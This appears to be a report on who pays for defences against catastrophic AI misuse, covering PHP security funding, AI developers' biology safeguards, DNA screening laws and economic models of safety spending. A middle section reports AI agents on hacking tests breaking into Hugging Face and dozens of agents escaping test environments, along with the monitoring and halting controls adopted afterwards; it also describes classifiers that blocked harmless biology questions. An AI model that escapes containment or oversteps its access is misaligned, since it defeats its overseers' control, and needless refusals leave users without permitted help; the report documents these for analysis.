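Binance responded much as the ransomware victims in the earlier study did. It is spending more on AI-enabled detection and setting up a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Binance survived the attack and could learn from it, but a smaller exchange might have collapsed and left its customers with the loss.

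### The PHP flaws

PHP is a free programming language that runs up to 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used AI models, and that OpenAI said frontier AI had found them before attackers did. But a PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a separate problem found in PHP's first external security audit, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). One colleague suggested a possible way to exploit it, but nobody could make it work, and the team turned to clearer problems.

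It was also hard to fix. The security team drew up several fixes, but each caused problems. One broke existing programs, another made it easier to knock websites offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The team needed a consensus and couldn't reach one for months. The PHP Foundation, a charity that supports the language, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

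That lack of resources is striking for software so many companies depend on:

- **The audit.** Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, paid for it. It covered only the most critical code because of the limited budget, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).
- **The staff.** The foundation's director is its only full-time employee. She works with 14 part-time contractors and an unpaid board, according to Открытые системы's *PHP Foundation* (2026).
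- **The budget.** The foundation planned to spend up to $900,000 in 2025, according to its *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). The money comes from donations and grants, including hundreds of small donors on Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page, where monthly gifts start at $5.
- **The release.** A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages for the emergency fix, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

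Security firms also look for the flaws, and a famous discovery can bring them customers. They have less to gain from repairing shared software, because a fix that works attracts little attention and everyone gets it for free.

Website operators spent the day of the emergency working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed properly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out. Some European government sites went offline for a time. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks by October 26.

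A rough example shows why so few users pay in advance. Suppose the emergency cost 100,000 organisations one day of staff time each, worth $400. The total would be $40 million, more than 40 times the foundation's planned budget for 2025. A contribution of $9 from each organisation would have doubled that budget. But one organisation acting alone would have had to pay the whole $900,000 to avoid a $400 loss, and it would have protected its competitors for free. PHP's security is a public good, like protection from catastrophe, although the harm here is much more ordinary.

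More money might not have prevented the emergency, because the team's disagreement was partly technical and a larger group can find it even harder to agree. Still, extra paid developers could have tested the competing fixes or helped add-on authors adapt to one of them. PHP also had some funding before the crisis. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds work on open-source software. The grant covers one position for six months. PHP Architect's podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* credits the foundation's funding with having PHP ready for the flaws.

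After the emergency, the foundation asked companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security. The foundation benefits if they agree, but its case is strong. A company that contributes will probably gain from safer software, but it would gain nearly as much if it let others pay instead.

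## Who pays for defences against catastrophic AI misuse?

Frontier developers, investors, charities and governments all pay for some of these defences. Developers have spent money on defences against biological threats even though no attacker is known to have caused mass casualties with the help of AI. This counts against the idea that security spending only follows losses, but much of the developers' spending is voluntary, and some useful defences depend on companies that gain almost nothing by providing them.

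### Anthropic's biology safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable, and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

The safeguards on Fable 5 include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. At launch they caught almost every question about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies this by citing the company's tests, which found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "significant uplift", meaning abilities that person couldn't find anywhere else. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active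 biological and chemical weapons programmes. It does not cite any attack in which someone had used AI.

Anthropic gives no budget for this work, but its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the system. The safeguards also annoyed some customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but anyone who used the model for biology would have run into them constantly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped halfway through a task.

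In August Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that diverts about 85% fewer biology requests. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design, because the same knowledge can help a drug developer or a weapon maker. Anthropic advises against using any Fable model, including the newer Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development. Organisations doing such work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model without some restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So the company is still turning away some business, or at least making it harder to get.

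The safeguards also help Anthropic make money. The company said waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Suppose a model earns $300 million a month and crude classifiers let the developer sell it two months sooner. Spending $50 million on those classifiers would bring in $600 million in extra sales, mostly from customers who never ask about biology.

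This calculation works only for a developer that refuses to release the model without safeguards. A developer willing to release it without them would get the same $600 million and save the $50 million. The commercial case for safeguards therefore depends on some other constraint on the developer, such as its own published policy, the law or fear of a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's spending before and after incidents

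OpenAI adopted such a policy before the incidents of 2026. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the top level, "Critical".

Some of OpenAI's later measures followed incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced stronger security for its research systems and more monitoring of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these changes to the break-in and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

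| Date | Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI makes release of High-capability models conditional on safeguards | Concern about what models might do |
| June 2026 | Anthropic blocks almost all biology questions on Fable 5 | The company's own tests |
| August 2026 | OpenAI strengthens isolation and monitoring of research models | The Hugging Face break-in and a forecast about Astra |
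| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools, and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also set teams of its own models to try to escape their isolated environments. The company said the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

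These reactive measures mostly guard against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, while the biology safeguards are meant to stop a person from using the model to kill people. Developers therefore seem to have spent more in advance on deliberate misuse than the usual pattern would predict. The two kinds of defence overlap somewhat, since monitoring that spots a model hacking on its own may also spot a criminal who has told it to hack.

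Outside pressure now plays a larger part. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes, and wants a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI has also brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and it could drop those most easily.

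Anthropic also puts some effort into strengthening possible targets. Through a project with the US government, it first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. They can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Because these organisations are also customers, this work serves both the public interest and Anthropic's own.

### Did developers spend on the right danger?

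A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives one reason to doubt the biology spending. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, and a randomly chosen group of them could get help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks, which is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

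The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, though. If it had two equal groups and 10% of the people without AI finished the tasks, about 27% of those with AI would have to finish for the trial to have a good chance of detecting an improvement. It also didn't test trained biologists, who would have less to learn about lab work and might get more out of the advice.

The models have improved since then too. Fable 5 came out about a year after the ones in the trial, and Anthropic says it can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. That claim rests on the company's own assessments, and doing such tasks well isn't the same as being able to guide a person through hands-on work. A trial of 2025 models therefore can't establish that a 2026 model is dangerous or that it is safe.

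Spending on safeguards in 2025 may have been sensible even if the danger was small then, because safeguards take time to develop. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic needed weeks of work just to make its classifier less clumsy. A developer that had waited for a trial to show clear harm before starting would have had to release its model without adequate safeguards or withhold it.

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that developers concentrate too much on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus, and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but give no details on chemical or explosive attacks. Each threat involves different technical steps, so a test for one is weak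 evidence about the others.

If Hersman and Nelson are right, developers focus most on pandemics caused by engineered viruses, which is the reverse of what this report's first claim predicts. Terrorists have used explosives many times, and a Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but nobody has yet caused such a pandemic.

Putting pandemics ahead of chemical attacks could be a reasonable choice. If an AI-assisted chemical attack had a 1-in-50 chance each year of killing 100 people, and an engineered pandemic had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million, the expected deaths would be 2 a year from the first and 100 from the second. But these odds are invented, and testing for chemical threats need not reduce testing for pandemics. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who asks a model about explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack, so ignoring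 such requests could mean missing an early warning.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument because they don't count tests or compare budgets, and a company may run tests that it doesn't publish. OpenAI gives its models a single rating for biological and chemical risk, which suggests that it does consider chemical weapons, but the rating doesn't show how much work goes into each.

They attribute the companies' attention to these weapons to genuine concern and the risk of legal liability. A vivid demonstration may also have helped, because it showed officials what a catastrophe might look like without one having to happen. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed box of test tubes to a building beside the White House. According to Casagrande, the tubes held ingredients for a deadly pathogen, and a chatbot had helped with the plan.

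### Investors

Investors have put modest sums into start-ups that want to sell biological defences. Valthos builds software to detect biological threats and speed up the development of treatments. In October 2025 it announced $30 million in funding from backers that included OpenAI and the venture capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund. The following month, Red Queen Bio, which aims to develop medical defences as quickly as AI increases the threat, announced $15 million, with OpenAI as the lead investor.

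Investors normally want a return, and it isn't obvious where it will come from. Few private customers will buy a treatment for a disease that doesn't exist. The most likely buyers are governments, and drug companies that can use the same tools against ordinary diseases. OpenAI has an extra motive to invest, because it would suffer if someone used its models to cause a pandemic. That makes it a more committed backer than most, but it also means much of the interest in these two companies comes from inside the AI industry.

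Governments are not very dependable customers. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, because it considered them ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. That is about 11 times the combined funding announced by Valthos and Red Queen Bio. An investor might reasonably want a higher return before backing a company that depends on public contracts, or instead choose one that sells fraud detection to banks.

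### Charities and company foundations

Charities can fund work that has no customers. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to be split between health research and "AI resilience", which covers technical ways to help society cope with the risks of AI.

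The $25 billion is hard to compare with other budgets. The foundation didn't say at the time how much would go to resilience or over how many years, and resilience includes risks much less serious than mass-casualty attacks. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a setback for the company would leave less money for defences. A catastrophe involving one of OpenAI's models could cause such a setback.

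Some charities pay for defences indirectly, by trying to change what others have to do. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. The fund wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate scientists can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

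Campaigners can achieve a lot with little money by sponsoring laws. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored a California law on DNA screening that the governor signed in September 2026. The suppliers, rather than the groups, will pay for the screening.

### Governments

Governments pay for institutes that test AI models, largely for national security. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. A public tester has less reason than a developer to play down what it finds, and other parts of government can use its results.

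Companies can't do some of this work well alone. Hersman and Nelson point out that governments hold the classified intelligence on who might attack and how, while developers know what their models can do and can see suspicious behaviour by users. They want joint bodies whose staff have clearance to see both kinds of information. Without this shared access, a developer may spend money testing for the wrong attacker.

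Pandemic defence costs far more. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy put government spending in that area at £1.5 billion a year, 15 times the taskforce's initial budget. That money also protects people against natural outbreaks, which they have experienced repeatedly, so it can't all count as spending on AI misuse or even on tail risks. But hospitals, vaccines and disease surveillance work against an engineered virus too, so spending prompted by past outbreaks can also provide some protection against an attack nobody has seen.

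### Who pays to screen DNA orders?

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from a supplier or make it themselves with a benchtop machine. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with a database of dangerous pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Screening is a second line of defence against someone who has got dangerous advice from an AI model, because the advice is much less useful without the materials.

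DNA suppliers are the first to pay for safeguards against misuse of their products. Under a 2024 federal framework, they must screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). The benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have caught a disease made with that DNA, almost none of whom buy DNA themselves.

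Suppose a supplier has sales of $50 million a year and screening costs it $1 million. Rivals that don't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, so 5% of its customers leave, which costs it another $500,000 at a 20% profit margin. Suppose too that there is a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that one of its orders contributes to the $500 billion catastrophe, and that screening halves this chance.

- Society avoids $2.5 million a year in expected harm.
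- The supplier pays $1.5 million.
- The supplier, which has only $100 million to lose, avoids $500 a year in expected losses of its own.

A careful supplier in this position loses money and customers by doing what is best for the public. If every supplier has to screen, customers can't switch to a cheaper one that doesn't, and the supplier can recover its $1 million by raising prices 2%. Scientists then pay slightly more for DNA, and the taxpayers and drug companies that fund them bear most of the cost.

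Many suppliers screen voluntarily. Supporters of the California law told the Senate committee that many firms already followed the framework and that it put minimal burdens on legitimate research, so screening may cost less than in the example. Suppliers also have reputations to protect, and the supporters argued that one incident could destroy public trust in the industry and cause a backlash. But a supplier with little reputation to lose has little reason to screen, and Sentinel Bio's 80% target for 2030 suggests that coverage is still well short of complete.

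### From guidance to rules

American policy has moved back and forth on whether screening should be voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from the first federal guidance in 2010, which suppliers could ignore, to an executive order in 2023 that made screening a condition of government research funding. Another executive order reversed this in May 2025. Federal agencies then had to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes, and they took until November 2026 to do so.

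A rule can fail partly over who pays for it. In 2021 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required suppliers to use approved screening methods. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because the state health department would have had to charge companies fees before the programme existed. He also asked whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem.

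In 2026 California's governor signed a simpler law, AB 1864, which *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents as a way to keep powerful biological tools out of the wrong hands. Suppliers must follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement that they do (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). The attorney general takes offenders to court, so the state doesn't need to set up and fund a licensing programme.

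The federal government announced its own policy on November 5. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not apply in full until about October 2027.

| | California law | Federal policy |
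|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 30, 2026 | Announced November 5, 2026 |
| Whose purchases it covers | Anyone in California, plus DNA and machines made there | Researchers with federal funding |
| Main duty | Suppliers follow the 2024 framework and publish a statement | Researchers use approved suppliers, which screen |
| Cost of not screening | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of sales to federally funded researchers |

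An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum penalty at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so the supplier in the example would have saved money by paying the fine instead of spending $1 million on screening. The maximum is now $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, which makes screening cheaper, provided the state catches the offence and a court imposes a fine near the maximum.

The federal government pays for a lot of American biology, so its policy can set conditions for suppliers that want to sell to the researchers it funds. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt hopes that these suppliers will then screen every order, because that may be simpler than running two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening because they want to sell in the United States. Britain, the European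 Union and New Zealand are also working on rules.

Neither rule covers a privately funded laboratory in, say, Texas that buys DNA made outside California. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could close that gap with a law that has already been drafted. The federal policy gives much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it was unclear whether the money would arrive. Esvelt expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have much more work.

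Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

Suppliers have good reason to support compulsory screening, because it removes the advantage of rivals that don't screen. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes this case and argues that companies refusing to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins also sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which the industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, an established supplier could favour requirements that a small competitor would struggle to afford.

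AI developers also support compulsory screening. Anthropic backed the California bill, and OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026. Their support helps, but it costs them little because suppliers pay for the screening. The developers benefit because screening makes them less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

These rules arrived before any AI-enabled attack, but Hopkins lists biosecurity incidents among the reasons for the political momentum, along with national security concerns that both parties share. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). But a defence against a danger that hasn't materialised is easy to postpone. The industry had a voluntary system for well over a decade, and the federal requirement that replaced it lapsed for 18 months.

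### Would voluntary spending survive competition?

Customers already press developers to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the changes in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. A biologist whose question is blocked can complain or switch to another developer, but the people the safeguard protects don't know it exists.

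Anthropic's August change was still probably an improvement. Its old classifier had blocked many harmless questions, and the company checked that the new one would still generally catch dangerous ones. Letting more students get help understanding a lab result doesn't endanger the public. Later changes are more worrying, because once the easy corrections run out, each further concession to customers will also help attackers.

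Competition can also weaken a developer's commitment to safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge relaxing its requirements, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes some sense because attackers can switch to the less protected model. But if every developer adopted a similar clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their standards.

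Developers are probably more likely to keep safeguards that cost them little. A classifier that affects fewer than 5% of sessions is a small handicap because most customers never notice it. Delaying a release is much more expensive. A model that earns $300 million a month loses about $110 million in sales if a pause delays its release by 11 days, and a rival may permanently win some of those customers.

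OpenAI has accepted such delays. It paused training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety. But the delays came soon after a public incident, while the company was under close scrutiny, so they are weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave after several quiet years.

The company itself doubts that restraint by individual developers will last. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post by OpenAI and two of its leaders, which argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground and that the pause brought a competitive disadvantage. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules and writes that AI companies "largely set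 their own rules" for managing these risks.

OpenAI would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors, and Lehane wants them to apply only to the handful of companies with the most capable models. Still, his argument is stronger because OpenAI says acting alone has already hurt it. OpenAI now supports some California bills that it had declined to endorse, and Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in what its models can do. Here again, a company responded to a capability rather than a loss, although supporting a bill costs much less than complying with one.

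Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach today's most advanced systems and become widely available. A safeguard on Fable 5 protects the public only until someone can get the same help from a model without one. After that, protection would have to come from DNA suppliers, vaccine makers and hospitals, and an AI developer's safety budget pays for very little of their work.

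## How much spending on rare AI catastrophes would be justified?

There is a good case for spending more than donors spend now, but nobody can support a precise figure. The right amount depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how many people it would kill and how much spending can reduce the risk. The best-known estimate, at least 1% of US GDP a year, is less reliable than it looks because the model behind it seems to contain a mistake.

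### What is it worth to avoid a 1% risk?

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Such figures come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people typically pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) valued a life at $10 million to estimate how much to spend on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person each year, or about 6% of GDP.

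Removing the whole risk would be worth at most about $100,000 per person. Spending 1% of GDP a year for 20 years would cost each person about $17,000, so it would have to remove at least about a sixth of the risk to be worthwhile.

The calculation gives no weight to future generations, since people are paying only for their own survival. Jones also compares it with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He warns against relying on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

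Jones considers 1% a conservative risk because the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His figure covers both people using AI to kill and an AI system turning on humanity, so only part of any budget based on it would go to preventing misuse.

### How well would the money work?

Jones then built a model in which people can spend part of their income on safety for ten years before facing a one-time risk of extinction. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk to 0.75%.

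In Jones's model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

These results seem far too high, given what Jones assumes a life is worth. The table compares the cost per person over ten years with the value of the risk removed, at $10 million a life.

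| Assumption | Best spending in Jones's model, per year | Cost per person over ten years | Risk removed | Value of that per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | $134,000 | 0.33 points | $33,000 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | $71,000 | 0.11 points | $11,000 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | $197,000 | 0.80 points | $80,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $106,000 | 0.43 points | $43,000 |

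In the baseline, people would pay $134,000 each for safety worth $33,000. This appears to happen because the model measures the value of a life in years of income but measures spending as a share of income over ten years, without converting between the two. Safety therefore looks ten times cheaper than it is. With the units corrected, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

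The simulations use the same formula, so they have the same problem. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, repeats the 8% average.

The 1% figure could still be right, because the baseline makes the pessimistic assumption that spending $31 trillion, a whole year of US GDP, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person $8,500, which is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.91% or lower. In the baseline, it would cut the risk only to 0.97%. If a year's GDP could remove 85% of the removable half of the risk instead of 50%, spending 1% a year would roughly break even.

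Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. The first few billion dollars probably reduce risk by far more than Jones's formula implies, since funders can start with cheap measures such as screening DNA orders. The formula spreads the benefit fairly evenly over trillions of dollars.

### What donors spend now

The best current estimate of actual spending covers only donors. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest published in mid-2026, lists the main charitable funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money, followed by the adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation.

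Many of these numbers are the compiler's best guesses. The bulletin lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 total as $400 million, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. The same post reports $168 million for 2024 and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Biosecurity grants are separate and total more than $150 million so far this year.

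The total counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. It also includes work that has little to do with mass casualties, such as the welfare of AI systems and the effects of AI on young people. A larger problem is that it leaves out what governments and AI developers spend themselves. Developers don't publish comparable budgets. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated their staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with the money spent on making models more powerful.

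One per cent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, or 170 times what donors expect to give in 2026. If developers and governments together spent ten times as much as donors, total spending would still be about a sixteenth of that $310 billion. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Older comparisons made the gap look even wider. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2025, cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate that AI safety funding was a little over $100 million in 2024, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for that year. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses a narrow definition, counting research on reducing existential and similar risks from advanced AI. Estimates of how far spending falls short therefore depend on what they count.

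A simpler test is whether the current $1.8 billion is worth spending. It comes to about $5 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending is justified if it lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 2 million. That is a small reduction, and a similarly small one would justify the next billion.

But donors may struggle to spend more money well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, claims that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter replied that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million. The post's author answered that some groups could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A funder with that standard may turn down projects that would easily pass the $10 million test.

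### When the worst case decides the answer

Jones's calculation limits the possible loss, because the worst outcome is that everyone dies and each life is valued at $10 million. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed what can happen without a limit, in a result about climate change known as the "dismal theorem". *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the mathematics.

Weitzman asked how much people would give up today to be certain of one extra unit of consumption in the future. The poorer they might be by then, the more that unit is worth. Under a common assumption, someone who is ten times poorer values it 100 times as much. If each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, each one therefore adds ten times as much to the unit's expected value.

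| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Every further row adds ten times as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman argued that when people have little evidence about how bad things could get, the chances of extreme outcomes fall even more slowly than in this example.

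He dealt with this by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, linked to the value of a statistical life. This makes the total finite, but it depends heavily on the floor. In the table, stopping after the second row gives 11 and stopping after the third gives 111. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for any particular budget, because the budget would depend mostly on an assumption about the worst case.

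*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails wherever statistical averages are unreliable. The Australian Treasury lecture argues for keeping it, because dropping it would leave no disciplined way to weigh the size of the loss. The lecture also notes that Jones's result doesn't rely on Weitzman's theorem.

### Several catastrophes, one budget

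Even a sound estimate for AI isn't enough to set the budget. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily try to prevent them all, even if preventing each one alone would be worth the cost.

Suppose there are five threats, and people would give up 25% of their income to remove any one of them. Removing each costs 21% of income. Each project is worth its cost on its own, but all five together would cost 105% of income. Paying for some projects makes the others harder to justify well before the money runs out, because people who have already paid to remove two threats are poorer, and giving up another 21% hurts them more.

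This matters a great deal for a proposal to spend 5% or 15% of GDP on AI, because similar arguments apply to nuclear war and natural pandemics. It matters much less for the current $1.8 billion, which is about 0.006% of US GDP. Doubling that would barely reduce what society could spend on other defences.

Saving people from an AI catastrophe is worth less if something else is likely to kill them soon afterwards. Jones mentions this but expects it to have little effect on his results, because he thinks the other risks are small.

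### What if nobody knows the odds?

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and a large enough imagined loss can justify any budget. The table shows the most that Americans should pay each year to remove a risk spread over 20 years, counting only American lives, valued at $10 million each.

| Deaths | 0.01% chance over 20 years | 0.1% chance | 1% chance |
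|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 10 million | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Everyone, about 340 million | $17 billion | $170 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Someone who sees a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills a million people could conclude that donors already spend too much, while someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction could conclude that donors spend almost nothing. Past records can't settle this disagreement.

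The size of the loss is also disputed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic cost of human extinction at about $543.5 trillion, using methods that include adding up the world's wealth. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss of 8 billion people would be $80,000 trillion, about 150 times as much. With that higher figure, even a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion.

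Expert surveys give only rough estimates of these risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach than extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The experts may believe that, or they may have judged each risk without considering the total.

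Experts may also share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones and others for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, when it might have reasons to help them. This criticism applies less to misuse, where the attacker wants to do harm.

The objection applies most strongly to budgets based only on the size of a loss, because they don't account for how much the money would reduce that loss. A useful estimate therefore has to cover how a catastrophe would happen and what could stop it.

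### Estimating events that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Past records cover only the first group. The paper aims to identify events in the third group and then estimate their probability and cost.

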